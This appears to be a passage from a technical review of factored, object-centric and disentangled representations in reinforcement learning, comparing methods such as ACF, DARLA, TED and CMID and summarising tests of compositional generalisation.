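These figures compare ways of choosing a quarter of the bank, so they don't measure how much concepts improve on other representations. In an additional test on a bird-recognition data set, the algorithm chose the same 112 of 312 attributes that earlier researchers had picked by hand. This gives the algorithm only limited support, because a rule that takes the attributes that vary most chose the same 112.

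Concepts defined by thresholds can also depend on one another. For example, if a cart's speed is above 1, it is also above 0. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation, asks how designers should handle concepts that depend on one another, for instance in a hierarchy. It notes that most work on concept-based agents assumes the concepts are easy to perceive and predicts them all at a single layer of the network.

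### Objects as factors

In many recent experiments the factors are objects. An object-centric encoder, a perception network, turns an image into a small set of vectors called slots, ideally one per object. It can learn to do this without labels, often by reconstructing images from the slots. A slot usually holds an object's colour, shape and position together, so slots split the state differently from the classifiers for kind and position.

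In *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Yoon, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained agents on the same tasks with different inputs to find out when slots help. Each agent received one vector for the whole image, a vector for each region, a slot for each object, or the true state. In four of the tasks, the agent is a red ball among coloured shapes.

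When the ball only had to reach a blue square, most inputs gave success rates above 80 per cent, and slots had no special advantage. When the ball had to push the square to a target area, SLATE was the only pretrained object-centric encoder that did as well as the true state, with a success rate of about 80 per cent. An ordinary image network trained together with the policy did equally well.

When the ball had to find the odd one out, either the only object without a duplicate or the only one with a particular colour or shape, the agent using SLATE's slots reached 98 per cent success on both versions, close to the agents given the true state. The region vectors failed, and an object-centric encoder trained together with the policy reached only about 50 per cent. The policy has to compare slots because no single object reveals which one is odd, just as the robot has to compare the key's colour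 with the door's to know whether to try the door. When Yoon and colleagues replaced the transformer, a network that relates every slot to every other, with a simpler network, success on the two versions fell from 98 per cent to 24 and 23 per cent.

The true state was not always the better input. When the odd-one-out tasks included colours that had never occurred in training, the performance of agents given the true state fell from almost 100 per cent to 30 per cent or less. Their input gave each type of object an arbitrary number, and they had learned nothing about the new numbers. Agents with slots also got worse, but generally by less.

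In *Learning Dynamic Attribute-factored World Models for Efficient Multi-object Reinforcement Learning*, Feng and Magliacane (2023) divide each object further into attributes such as position and speed. They supply the list of object classes, such as box and switch, and train a classifier to recognise them. The attributes come from the simulator in one benchmark and from encoders trained beforehand in two others. The agent then learns which attributes influence which, first within one object and then between two objects that touch. The influencing attributes are the parents in a factored MDP, but all boxes share one pattern of influence, so adding a box doesn't require a new pattern. In a new environment, the agent estimates hidden properties such as friction from a few recorded runs and applies its old policy without further training.

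In the first benchmark, a robot arm learned to push cubes and flip switches with one or two objects at a time. In a test that only combined two cubes with two switches, the attribute-based agent succeeded 88.1 per cent of the time and another object-based method 91.2 per cent. When the test combined three cubes with three switches and also changed their masses and friction, the attribute-based agent succeeded 78.3 per cent of the time and the best rival 53.1 per cent. Almost all the rivals also received separate objects, so the gap reflects the structure within and between objects. The experiment has no agent that treats the same states as one list.

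### Factors against a single vector, and more objects than in training

*Hierarchical Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion* (Haramati, Qi and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison. One agent receives a set of vectors, one per object when it has the true state, and another receives a single vector. Both learn from recorded data with the same algorithm but different networks. A third agent adds subgoals to the first. Its generator proposes states a short way ahead, and the agent discards those it estimates to be out of reach and heads for the remaining one closest to the goal. The proposed subgoals tend to change few objects at once, which is useful. With the true state, subgoals for rearranging three cubes moved 1.4 cubes on average.

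| Task | Input | Single vector (%) | Separate objects (%) | Separate objects and subgoals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move three cubes to given places | true state | 34.3 | 51.5 | 82.5 |
| Stack cubes | true state | 19.3 | 29.0 | 43.5 |
| Move three cubes to given places | images | 0.0 | 25.0 | 64.3 |
| Set a drawer, window, button and cube | images | 17.5 | 53.0 | 61.5 |
| Push Tetris-like blocks into place | images | 3.4 | 31.6 | 61.4 |

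The last row gives the overlap between the blocks and their targets, and the others give success rates, all averaged over four runs. The rows with the true state are the best evidence in this group for the value of factoring, since both agents have the same information and success rises by about half. In the rows with images, the two agents also use different perception networks, which may explain part of the larger gap.

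Haramati and colleagues then tested the agents that had learned with three cubes on one to six cubes. An agent that takes the true state as one vector of fixed length can't even accept a fourth cube. The agent with objects and subgoals can, but its success falls quickly:

| Cubes | 1 | 2 | 3 (as in training) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with the true state (%) | 97.0 | 94.0 | 82.5 | 65.3 | 49.0 | 25.7 |
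| Success from images (%) | 94.5 | 77.0 | 64.3 | 38.3 | 19.3 | 9.5 |

Success fell from 82.5 per cent with three cubes to 25.7 per cent with six. Some decline is inevitable because each cube adds a chance to fail, but if the agent placed each cube with the same reliability regardless of the others, success with six would have been 68 per cent. Adding cubes makes the task longer as well as larger, and even perfect factors don't remove that difficulty. Without subgoals, success with six cubes was 10.5 per cent from the true state and 1.5 per cent from images.

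When their agent stacks blocks from images, Feng and Magliacane report a gentler decline, from 84 per cent with two blocks to 57 per cent with eight. Both figures are for the better of two encoders at those sizes.

### How accurate the factors have to be

Small random errors often do little harm. When Zhang and colleagues trained their attribute network on 10,000 images instead of a million, its error rate rose from under 0.1 per cent to 1.4 per cent, but success on the long block tasks dropped by only 0.9 per cent. Delfosse and colleagues made their program miss 5 per cent of objects and blurred positions by about 3 pixels, and the neural version of their agents still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo. But their object data came from the game's memory. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) later replaced that source with components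 that learn without labels.

Concept errors reduce performance more in other tasks. In CartPole, Raman and colleagues' agents scored 77 out of 100 with three concepts that were 95 per cent accurate, but no more than 43 when accuracy was 85 per cent.

Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026), in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, varied the quality of the factors. They saved an object-centric encoder at different stages of its training and gave each version to an agent that learns to predict future slots and plans with its predictions. When the task was to push a T-shaped block into place, planning success rose with how well the slots separated the objects (correlation 0.96), then levelled off once the separation was good. On a second task, with a robot arm and a cube, the gains levelled off early. Later versions of an encoder may be better in other ways too, so the correlation doesn't prove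 that separation is the cause.

Their robustness test gives weaker support for representing objects separately. The agent with slots coped best with changes such as new object colours, but an agent without object representations, which predicts features from a similar pre-trained vision network, was nearly as robust. The pre-trained features may therefore account for much of the apparent benefit of factoring. All the agents failed when an object's shape changed, since objects of different shapes respond differently to a push.

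Good predictions don't guarantee a good policy. In *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025) trained a model that describes each object with separate codes for properties such as position, size and appearance. It reconstructed images slightly better overall than DreamerV3, a leading model that doesn't represent objects separately, and predicted them about as well. Yet on a task of lifting a cube with a robot arm, policies that used the object codes learned to reach the cube but struggled to grasp it, and they did worse than DreamerV3.

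Ferraro and colleagues examined 39 moments when the arm touched the cube. The cube's codes began to change up to ten frames before contact, when only the arm was moving. The researchers suspect that these shifts disrupt the policy when it has to grasp, but they have not tested a remedy, and their comparison uses only two training runs.

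## Experiments in which the agent learns the factors from images

An agent with only a camera has to learn its factors, and images alone do not determine which factors are right. In October 2025, Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues introduced Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF), which uses the agent's own actions to find the factors. Their 2026 journal version adds tests of planning.

### How Action-Controllable Factorization works

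ACF learns from recorded transitions, each consisting of an image, an action and the next image. It uses no labels or rewards. One of the actions has to be "do nothing", because ACF compares the other actions with it.

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues use a desk lamp to explain the comparison. One switch turns the lamp on or off, and the other changes its light between warm and cold. The lamp may also flicker or change colour on its own, but rarely. Comparing the results of pressing only the power switch with those of leaving the lamp alone isolates the on/off factor. The same comparison with the colour switch isolates the colour factor.

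When the lamp is off and warm, pressing the power switch turns it on with probability 0.95. Without a press, it comes on with probability 0.05. The colour changes with probability 0.02 in either case.

| Next state | Probability after pressing power | Probability after doing nothing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| On, warm | 0.931 | 0.049 | 19 |
| On, cold | 0.019 | 0.001 | 19 |
| Off, warm | 0.049 | 0.931 | 1/19 |
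| Off, cold | 0.001 | 0.019 | 1/19 |

The ratio depends on whether the lamp is on but not on its colour, because the colour's probabilities cancel. The conversion from states to images affects the probabilities under both actions equally, so it cancels too, and the agent can estimate the ratio from images before it knows any factors. To do this, the agent trains a classifier to distinguish transitions that followed the action from transitions that followed doing nothing. If both kinds are equally common and the lamp is now on, an ideal classifier assigns a 95 per cent probability to the switch having been pressed, which corresponds to a ratio of 19.

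To connect these ratios to separate factors, ACF converts each image into a short list of numbers z₁, …, z_K, its learned variables. A network then scores each variable's possible next value, given the action and all the current variables. These scores are called energies, and a next state is likely if its energies have a high sum:

P(z′ | z, a) ∝ exp[E₁(z₁′, a, z) + … + E_K(z_K′, a, z)]

Exponentiating a sum gives a product, so this formula has one term per factor, as in a factored MDP. The classifier for action a adds up the differences between the energies for a and the energies for doing nothing, written a₀:

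log r = Σᵢ [Eᵢ(zᵢ′, a, z) − Eᵢ(zᵢ′, a₀, z)]

If the learned variables are power and colour, the power switch changes only the power term. In practice, each classifier also receives, as counterexamples, transitions that followed the other actions.

Two more training goals keep the code informative. The model is trained to use the energies to pick out the real next state from a batch of others and to identify the action that led from one image to the next. Neither goal favours the right variables, since a rotated code can meet both equally well.

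### What the theorem requires

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that each learned variable is a one-to-one function of a single true factor if four conditions hold:

1. The true states form one connected, continuous region. States and images correspond one to one, with small changes in one giving small changes in the other, and the same is true of images and the learned code.
2. Every factor has at least one action that affects it differently from doing nothing.
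3. The energies match the true dynamics of each variable.
4. Each action's energies differ from those for doing nothing in at most one learned variable.

The proof is based on how the log ratio for an action responds to small changes in the true factors. The ratio for the power switch changes only with power. By condition 4 (sparsity), it also depends on only one learned variable. That variable can't respond to colour, because the ratio would then respond to colour too. Condition 1 prevents a variable from depending on power in some states and colour in others.

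Sparsity is a property of the training outcome, not of the agent's world. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues conjecture that competition between the classifiers promotes it, since two classifiers that rely on the same variable would be worse at telling their actions apart. They don't prove this, and in some cases the loss doesn't favour sparsity.

Suppose that doing nothing leaves z₁ and z₂ at 0, apart from independent normal noise of variance 1. One action raises z₁ by 1 and another raises z₂ by 1. The log ratio for the first action is z₁′ − ½. In the rotated variables u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, it equals u′/√2 + v′/√2 − ½, which is still a sum with one term per variable. The classifiers are therefore just as accurate with u and v, although each action now changes both. The two codes also do equally well on the other two training goals, so only the network's architecture or the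 course of training could favour z₁ and z₂.

Variables with only two values would be easier to identify. For example, a code for the lamp could consist of colour and the exclusive-or of power and colour. The ratio for the power switch is then 19 if these two variables differ and 1/19 if they agree, and no sum of one term per variable has this pattern. Additive energies would therefore rule out this code even without sparsity. ACF's continuous variables don't have this advantage, but those of an agent with one classifier per factor would.

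### Disentanglement scores

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues tested ACF in four small worlds, which the agent sees as 32 × 32 pixel images. In Grid2D, the agent moves on a continuous plane. FourRooms and DoorKey are grid worlds in which it turns and walks, and in Taxi it drives a passenger across a 5 × 5 grid to one of four destinations. The last three worlds have discrete positions, so they don't strictly meet the theorem's first condition.

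The experiments compared ACF with three other methods. Generalized Contrastive Learning (GCL) is a form of nonlinear ICA that uses side variables. Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity (DMS), by Lachapelle and colleagues, penalises the number of links among variables and between actions and variables. Markov State Abstractions learns to predict transitions and identify actions but does not try to separate factors.

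To score a code, the researchers trained small networks to predict each true factor from each learned variable alone. The score, R², is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a prediction no better than always guessing the factor's average. They paired variables with factors so that the total score, after subtracting what the other true factors already reveal, was as high as possible. In Taxi, for example, the taxi's position reveals the position of a passenger riding in it. The table gives the mean score for the pairs, with the highest score outside the pairs in brackets, so a perfect code would score 1 (0).

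| World | ACF | GCL | DMS | Markov State Abstractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid2D | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.98 (0.00) | 0.63 (0.07) | 0.52 (0.87) |
| FourRooms | 0.79 (0.01) | 0.15 (0.08) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.08 (0.06) |
| Taxi | 0.64 (0.35) | 0.53 (0.53) | 0.22 (0.22) | 0.28 (0.31) |
| DoorKey | 0.49 (0.71) | 0.40 (0.46) | 0.22 (0.52) | 0.13 (0.31) |

ACF has the highest paired score in every world, but it recovers the factors almost perfectly only in Grid2D. Its lead is largest in FourRooms, where the effect of an action depends on which way the agent faces. A step forward changes the horizontal position if the agent faces east and the vertical position if it faces north. DMS, which looks for one pattern of links that holds in all states, struggled to converge in FourRooms. In Taxi and DoorKey, the confidence intervals for ACF and GCL overlap.

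ACF's figure in brackets is also worst in DoorKey, at 0.71, which is higher than any other method's. At least one learned variable there contains a lot of information about a factor that belongs to another variable. The door's position is also a problem because it stays fixed during an episode and no action affects it. ACF therefore has no basis for separating it from the rest, although DMS partly identified it.

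A second test replaces one learned variable at a time with its average and measures how much worse a network then predicts each true factor. ACF again came first in all four worlds. Its score, averaged over two measures of how cleanly variables and factors correspond, was 0.63 in FourRooms (the best rival scored 0.48), 0.56 in Taxi (0.50) and 0.48 in DoorKey (0.28).

The researchers also removed parts of ACF and retrained it on DoorKey. In this comparison, the complete method had a paired score of 0.57. Without the classifiers that contrast actions, it scored 0.51, and the intervals overlap. Without the goal of picking out the real next state, it scored 0.20. Much of the separation in DoorKey therefore seems to come from the additive energies and the prediction goal, and less from the contrast between acting and doing nothing, which motivates the method.

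### Planning with the learned factors

For the planning tests in Taxi, Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues trained each encoder, froze it, and then trained models of the transitions and rewards on its code. One kind of model treats the code as a single vector. The other predicts each variable only from the variables it depends on, which the ENCO algorithm identifies. Two simple planners chose what to do by simulating many possible action sequences with these models.

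Planning worked best with the true, expert-specified factors, and ACF's code consistently came second. ENCO's models also did significantly better on ACF's code than on those of the other three methods. Prediction error, however, was lowest for the expert's factors, followed by GCL's code and then ACF's. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues suggest that GCL's code may lose information the task requires, even though it is easier to predict.

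This is evidence that better factors make better models, but it doesn't show that they reduce the data needed. Taxi has at most about 2,600 states, and each method trained on 150,000 transitions that covered all states and actions. With more than 50 transitions per state, a table with one row per state would also have had plenty of data. The experiments also did not test whether the factors help with a different task.

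ACF requires the effect of an action to appear immediately, so it may miss the delayed effects that are common in robots with continuous motor commands. It also requires the controllable factors to be visible. The walking Ant of Gomez and colleagues presents another obstacle, because turning changes where a wall lies relative to the Ant, but none of the Ant's skills changes a wall into a target. An object's position might therefore qualify as controllable, but its kind would not, so the theorem would not guarantee the separation of "wall" from "left".

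### DARLA and independent factors

Earlier methods used actions less and relied more on independence between factors. In *DARLA* (Higgins, Pal and colleagues, 2017), an agent first learned to encode images without rewards, then learned a task with the encoder frozen, and was finally tested on a changed version of the task without further training.

The encoder was a β-VAE, a variational autoencoder in which a weight β increases the penalty for codes that depart from independent normal variables. A large β makes the network encode less information, which often leads it to represent separate properties with separate variables. It can also make the network leave out small objects, as happened in one of the experiments. Higgins and colleagues solved this by using another trained network's features, instead of pixels, to compare each image with its reconstruction.

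Their clearest test used DeepMind Lab, a simulated 3D world, with pink and green rooms. The agent gained a point for collecting cans and balloons and lost one for hats and cakes. During training, balloons and cakes appeared in both rooms, but cans and hats appeared only in the green one. The test put cans and hats in the pink room. In other tests, a robot arm had to reach for an object under new camera angles and with new object colours, or in the real world after training in simulation.

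Across tasks and learning algorithms, the median improvement in transfer over agents without the special encoder was 2.7-fold. Two agents whose encoders were trained on the same images but without disentanglement transferred worse, so the encoder's extra training data can't explain the improvement. Disentanglement also correlated with transfer, at 0.6, across many versions of one agent. Higgins and colleagues produced these versions by varying β, which also changes how much information the code retains, so disentanglement may not be the only cause of the better transfer.

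During the first stage, the encoder received images of every kind of object in every room, so cans and hats in the pink room were a new combination only for the policy. The factors also varied independently in these images. For example, objects were placed at random while the arm reached for imaginary ones. An agent that collects its own images while pursuing a goal would rarely produce data in which the factors vary so independently.

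### TED and the order of images

Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Disentanglement of Representations for Improved Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, removed the separate first stage. Their method, TED, trains the encoder while the agent learns its task. A classifier has to decide whether two observations are consecutive, using a score that adds up one term per learned variable:

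Σᵢ ( |k₁zᵢ + k₂zᵢ′ + b| − (k₃zᵢ + b′)² ) + constant

Here zᵢ and zᵢ′ are the variable's values in the two observations, and each variable has its own learned coefficients. No term contains two different variables, so the classifier works best if each variable is informative about time on its own.

The false pairs are non-consecutive observations, taken either from different episodes or from the same one. For observations from different episodes, a colour that stays fixed within an episode is enough to identify the pair as false, so the code has to include that colour. Within the same episode these colours match, and a false pair can be identified only from things that move, such as the agent. Training with both kinds worked better than training with either alone.

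Dunion and colleagues changed the colours in simulated control tasks after training. Agents with TED often still performed well immediately after the change, and when they didn't, they recovered faster than the same agents without TED. TED also helped on unseen levels of two video games.

The disentanglement score measures how well a classifier can use the differences between two observations' codes to identify the one factor they share. TED raised this score for its base algorithm in all six comparisons, for instance from 0.56 to 0.79 on a task where a simulated finger spins an object. But CURL, which isn't designed to separate factors, scored 0.89 on that task, and 0.92 to TED's 0.64 in one of the pole-balancing comparisons. TED still recovered better from new colours in both cases, so a higher disentanglement score doesn't reliably mean better transfer.

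The proofs behind TED's classifier assume independent factors, but Dunion and colleagues acknowledge that the factors in an agent's experience are generally not independent. Haket's (2025) master's thesis, *Disentangling Latent Representations in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, extends TED with the more general side-variable theory of Hyvärinen and colleagues. It also studies colours that change gradually or suddenly within an episode, and reports better generalisation in several environments.

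### CMID and correlated factors

Factors are not independent if, say, aggressive drivers often have green cars. In *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Dunion, McInroe and colleagues, 2023), the agent controls one of two bodies that differ slightly in shape and need different policies. During training, body A is blue in 95 per cent of its episodes and body B is green in 95 per cent of its episodes, so the agent can usually recognise its body by colour. After training, the researchers reverse the colours or make them uninformative.

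In these episodes, colour and body share about 0.71 bits of information. A method that insists on independent variables therefore penalises the correct code. The new method, CMID, instead penalises the conditional mutual information

I(zₙ; all other variables | previous zₙ, previous action)

Once the agent knows the colour in the previous image, the body's shape adds no information about the current colour. The correct code therefore incurs no penalty, even though colour and shape are correlated.

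To estimate the penalty, the method finds transitions with similar previous values of zₙ and similar actions, and swaps the remaining variables between them. A second network learns to distinguish real codes from swapped ones, and the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable.

Immediately after the change of colours, CMID's returns were on average 77 per cent higher than those of its base algorithm, SVEA. CMID also beat TED and two other methods. In a further test on the cart-pole task with 216 new colours, the average return rose from 220 to 692 and the return with the worst colour from 166 to 379. A version that penalised unconditional mutual information did worse, so the conditioning matters.

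There is less evidence about the factors themselves. The usual disentanglement scores assume independent factors, so Dunion and colleagues instead mapped the pixels that influence each variable. With CMID, some variables responded mainly to the pole's length, while each of SVEA's variables responded to many parts of the image.

The penalty also can't guarantee this outcome. Colour and shape both stay fixed for an episode, and so does any mixture of them. The previous value of such a mixture determines its present value, so the other variables add nothing to the prediction. A noise-free code whose two variables each mix colour and shape would therefore incur no penalty either. The penalty can separate factors that change during an episode from those that don't, but it can't separate colour from shape.

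### Many small classifiers side by side

Hafner and colleagues' Dreamer agents learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and use it to train their policies. Recent versions describe each situation with many labels, each drawn from its own list. This description has the same form as the tuple z = (z₁, …, zₙ) that Gomez and colleagues proposed, and it has worked in complex settings such as Atari games and Minecraft.

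In *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Meyer, White and Machado (2023) studied such codes with an autoencoder that turns an image into several vectors. The autoencoder replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned list and uses the entry's number as the label, so each position in the code acts as a classifier.

Nothing forces any of these classifiers to correspond to a real factor, because the decoder reconstructs the image from the whole tuple and can adapt to any renaming of the tuples. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues note that this line of work on factored world models offers no theoretical or empirical guarantee that any factor is identified.

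Training a world model to predict each label separately could favour some codes over others, because separate predictions are less accurate than a joint one when chance affects two labels together. This effect disappears in a predictable world, where the current state and action determine every label. It could not affect the code in Meyer and colleagues' experiments on world models, because they froze the autoencoder before training the world model.

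These experiments used one million transitions from random walks in three small grid worlds. In the two harder worlds, world models with discrete codes were more accurate than those with ordinary continuous codes. The continuous models often failed on rare events, such as picking up a key or passing through a door. The difference in accuracy disappeared when the world models were large enough.

To find the source of the advantage, Meyer and colleagues kept the discrete code and changed only its format. One version represented each label as a one-hot vector, which has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The other used the list entry, a vector of continuous values. The one-hot version was far more accurate, although both contain the same information. The benefit therefore comes from the sparse format, not from any meaning in the labels.

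Agents also learned policies from the codes while the walls, keys and doors moved to new places at regular intervals. The table gives the average total reward per layout:

| Code | World with walls to cross | World with a key and a door |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete labels, one-hot | 674 | 1,324 |
| Sparse continuous | 574 | 1,033 |
| Dense continuous | 382 | 866 |
| No separate image training | 28 | 14 |

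The discrete code took longer to learn at first but adapted faster to new layouts, and the sparse continuous code gave part of that gain. These results suggest that an agent with many classifiers may transfer better than one with a dense code even if none of the classifiers has found a factor. Researchers would have to rule this out before crediting a gain to the factors, for example by giving another agent a scrambled code in the same format.

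### Conditions and scale

The methods differ in what they assume and in how closely their authors checked the factors.

| Method | What should favour the right factors | Test worlds | How the researchers checked the factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARLA | Factors vary independently in the images | 3D rooms, simulated and real robot arm | Varying one variable at a time, and a disentanglement score |
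| TED | Each factor has its own pattern over time, independent of the others | Simulated robots, two video games | A disentanglement score for the robots, none for the games |
| CMID | A variable's own past and the last action explain its links with the others | Simulated robots with correlated colours | Maps of influential pixels |
| ACF | Each action changes one factor, compared with doing nothing | Four small worlds | Predicting every factor from every variable |
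| Discrete codes | Nothing specific | Grid worlds, Atari, Minecraft | No check against true factors by Meyer and colleagues |

ACF has the most thorough check of its factors and the smallest worlds, because Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues chose simple worlds in which they could read the true factors. Their data also covered every part of those worlds, whereas agents with TED and CMID learned from what they encountered while practising their tasks.

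*Learning Disentangled Representations for Deep Reinforcement Learning using Self-Supervised Learning*, a master's thesis by Raman (2025), proposes two other training goals. One pushes the covariance between learned variables towards zero while requiring that the agent's actions can be recovered from those variables. The other learns which current variables are needed to predict each future one, and keeps that set small. Raman estimates that DoorKey on a 6 × 6 grid has about 20,000 states, while BlockedUnlockPickup, which adds an obstacle and a larger grid, has about a billion. The 150,000 transitions that ACF used could reach at most 0.015 per cent of BlockedUnlockPickup's states, so learned factors would have to be correct in states the agent had never seen.

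## Tests on combinations absent from training

Factored states should allow combinatorial generalisation. For example, an agent that has met targets only in other positions should act correctly when a target is behind it. Researchers test this by removing chosen combinations of factors from the training data and then testing on only those combinations. Most of these studies use image networks rather than agents, because an experimenter can generate synthetic images for every combination of factors and choose which to withhold.

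### What to withhold

Suppose the agent's world has a third factor, distance, with the values near, middle and far. There are then 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 combinations, and a researcher could withhold any of these sets:

| Withheld combinations | Combinations left for training |
|---|---|
| Only "target, behind, far" | 35 |
| "Target, behind" at every distance | 33 |
| All that include at least two of "target", "behind" and "far" | 28 |
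| All that include "behind" | 27 |
| All that include any of "target", "behind" and "far" | 12 |

In the first three rows, every value occurs somewhere in training, but in the last two, at least one value never does, so the agent can't have learned it and has nothing to recombine. For example, an agent that has never encountered anything behind it can't have learned what "behind" looks like. Haramati and colleagues used a third kind of test, in which the agent had to handle more cubes than it trained with.

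Withholding a single combination is a weak test. The agent has seen targets behind it at middle distance, which look much the same, so it can succeed by similarity without separating any factors. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) call this design "recombination-to-element", the design in the second row "recombination-to-range", and the design that removes a whole value "extrapolation".

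*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) orders such designs by a single number, c. The researcher reserves some values of every factor, chooses c, and withholds from training every combination with more than c reserved values. If the reserved values are "target", "behind" and "far", the rows with 12, 28 and 35 training combinations correspond to c = 0, 1 and 2. A network that has merged kind and position into one variable can still pass at c = 2, because "target, behind" occurs in training at other distances. It can't pass at c = 1, because no two reserved values occur together in training. With six factors, one such split tests all pairs of factors in a single training run, whereas withholding one pair at a time would take 15 runs.

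### Image networks with factored codes

In 2021, Montero and colleagues trained variational autoencoders on two sets of synthetic images. One shows a flat shape that varies in form, size, rotation and position, and the other shows a coloured solid in a room. Training pushed some models more strongly than others towards independent variables, so some learned much more disentangled codes.

When the researchers withheld a single group of images from training, such as ellipses of a certain size and rotation in one corner, all the models could reconstruct them. All the models failed when training contained no squares in the right half of the image, although it contained squares on the left and other shapes on the right. Disentanglement affected only the type of error. Models with mixed codes tended to draw a blob in the right place, while models with more factored codes drew a shape they had already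 seen there.

None of these codes was perfectly factored, which might explain the failure, so the researchers removed the encoder and gave the true factor values directly to the network that draws the image. It still couldn't draw squares on the right. They also tried a task that requires recombination, in which the network has to change one property of an image to match a second image. The error rose from 50 on the training images to 346 on the test images when they withheld a range of combinations, but it didn't rise when they withheld a single group.

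Encoders also fail on missing combinations. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) found that models with highly disentangled representations encoded these combinations close to ones they had seen, usually with the right position or colour but the wrong shape. A network trained to output the true value of each factor failed in the same way. This is a serious problem for an agent with one classifier per factor, even if its labels are correct. Its position classifier might recognise "behind" while its kind classifier mistakes the target for a wall.

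When Montero and colleagues withheld combinations of factors from training, the models succeeded on floor colour and wall colour but failed on shape and position. Floor colour and wall colour affect different pixels, so a network can learn each from its own part of the image, whereas shape and position jointly determine the same pixels. FactoRL's guarantees similarly require factors to affect separate pixels.

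### How later layers undo the factors

If a network receives perfect factors and still fails on new combinations, the layers that process those factors must be the cause. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) studied a simple case of this in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*. Their network receives the x and y coordinates of a spot, coded separately, and has to draw the spot. The training set includes every value of x and every value of y, but no spots in the central region of the image.

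Given a central position, the network typically draws several spots. Its output is roughly the sum of two drawings, one with the correct x and an average of the y values from training, the other with the correct y and an average of the x values. It has learned to overlay training images that match either coordinate, but the task requires an image that matches both. Measurements inside the network showed that x and y became more mixed from layer to layer.

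A policy could fail in a similar way. Suppose an agent whose task is to gather targets has learned to walk on when a target is ahead, to turn when one is at its side, and to walk on when a wall or nothing is behind it. If its network blends its responses to targets with its responses to things behind it, the result for a target behind it is mostly "walk on", which takes it away from the target. A policy table like the one Gomez and colleagues used has a simpler problem, because its row for (target, behind) is empty.

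With a factored model of the world, an agent can learn from walls that a left turn moves something from behind it to its left, and learn from targets what to do when one is on the left. It can then plan both steps for a target behind it, even if it has never taken them together. Pitis and colleagues rely on this kind of inference to generate transitions for training.

Liang and colleagues found two remedies for the drawing network. One gives each coordinate its own image-sized map and penalises complicated maps, which forces the network to represent x and y separately in the space where it draws. The other adds training images that show only one coordinate, as a vertical or horizontal stripe. A network trained only on stripes draws a cross at unseen positions, but adding a few spots from outside the withheld region trains it to draw only the intersection. With stripes and spots together,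 the data needed for 90 per cent accuracy grew in proportion to the image's width, whereas with spots alone it grew with the cube of the width. So far, this evidence comes from a toy problem with two factors.

### Separate networks and separate objects

The most extensive comparison of image networks supports keeping the factors apart throughout the network. Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 classifiers on six image sets, with correct labels for every factor. No model generalised properly at c = 0, where the test images contain factor values absent from training, and almost all were perfect when nothing was withheld. In between, accuracy usually fell as c fell. On two of the sets, most models were nearly 100 per cent accurate at c = 2 or above but performed poorly at c = 1.

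The researchers then compared three designs. An ordinary network shares its layers among all the factors. An Attribute Invariant Network has a separate first layer and a separate output for each factor but shares everything in between. The most separated design has a whole network per factor. The table gives the percentage of images with withheld combinations for which the model got every factor right, on four of the sets:

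| Image set | Shared network (%) | Separate first layers and outputs (%) | One network per factor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 41.6 | 54.0 | 70.8 |
| I-RAVEN | 11.3 | 66.2 | 76.1 |
| Cars3D | 33.9 | 43.9 | 46.7 |
| CLEVR | 24.7 | 54.3 | 54.0 |

Separate first layers and outputs add 6 to 16 per cent to the size of the network, while separate networks add 300 to 600 per cent. Even separate networks make many mistakes, though the measure is strict because it requires every classifier to be right. If six classifiers were each right 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, all six would be right only 74 per cent of the time.

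This is the closest available test of Gomez and colleagues' proposal to use one classifier per factor. It suggests that the classifiers should not share all their early layers. It can't show whether an agent would find the factors without labels.

Another approach is to separate the object from its background before describing it. In *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024) tested an object-centric model with slots on combinations of shape and colour that earlier models had failed to reconstruct. Its error on the withheld images was 9.8, compared with 180 for an ordinary autoencoder. Montero and colleagues consider errors below 20 hard to see.

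The slot model had more trouble with shapes at new rotations. It seemed to identify a heart at an unseen angle but reconstructed it poorly. The researchers suspected that a heart's notch at a new angle is a new local pattern rather than a recombination of known parts. They therefore built a set of shapes made of five squares, whose outlines contain only straight lines and right angles. A simplified version of the model could then reconstruct familiar shapes at unseen rotations, and some new shapes.

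The model's success at reconstruction did not extend to labels. A classifier that read the shape from the model's code was right 98 per cent of the time on familiar combinations but only 50 per cent on withheld ones. An agent that needs to identify an object would depend on the label, so a good reconstruction would not help it. Montero and colleagues ran each test with only one random seed.

### The defence of factored codes

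Despite the negative results, Montero and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that factored codes make networks easier to interpret and reduce the data needed for some later tasks. They suggested that disentanglement may be necessary for recombination but not sufficient, because a network also needs a way to combine the separate values while keeping them independent. They also left open the possibility that sufficiently rich training could produce recombination without factored codes.

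Defenders had also pointed to successes, such as a model that drew a room with a combination of colours it had never seen. Montero and colleagues replied that it was unclear which combinations had been excluded from training, so the test might have been one of the easy ones. Their 2022 study reproduced another success, in which the training images had no circles in the middle. When they added a second shape and kept only one of the two shapes out of the middle during training, the same kind of model failed.

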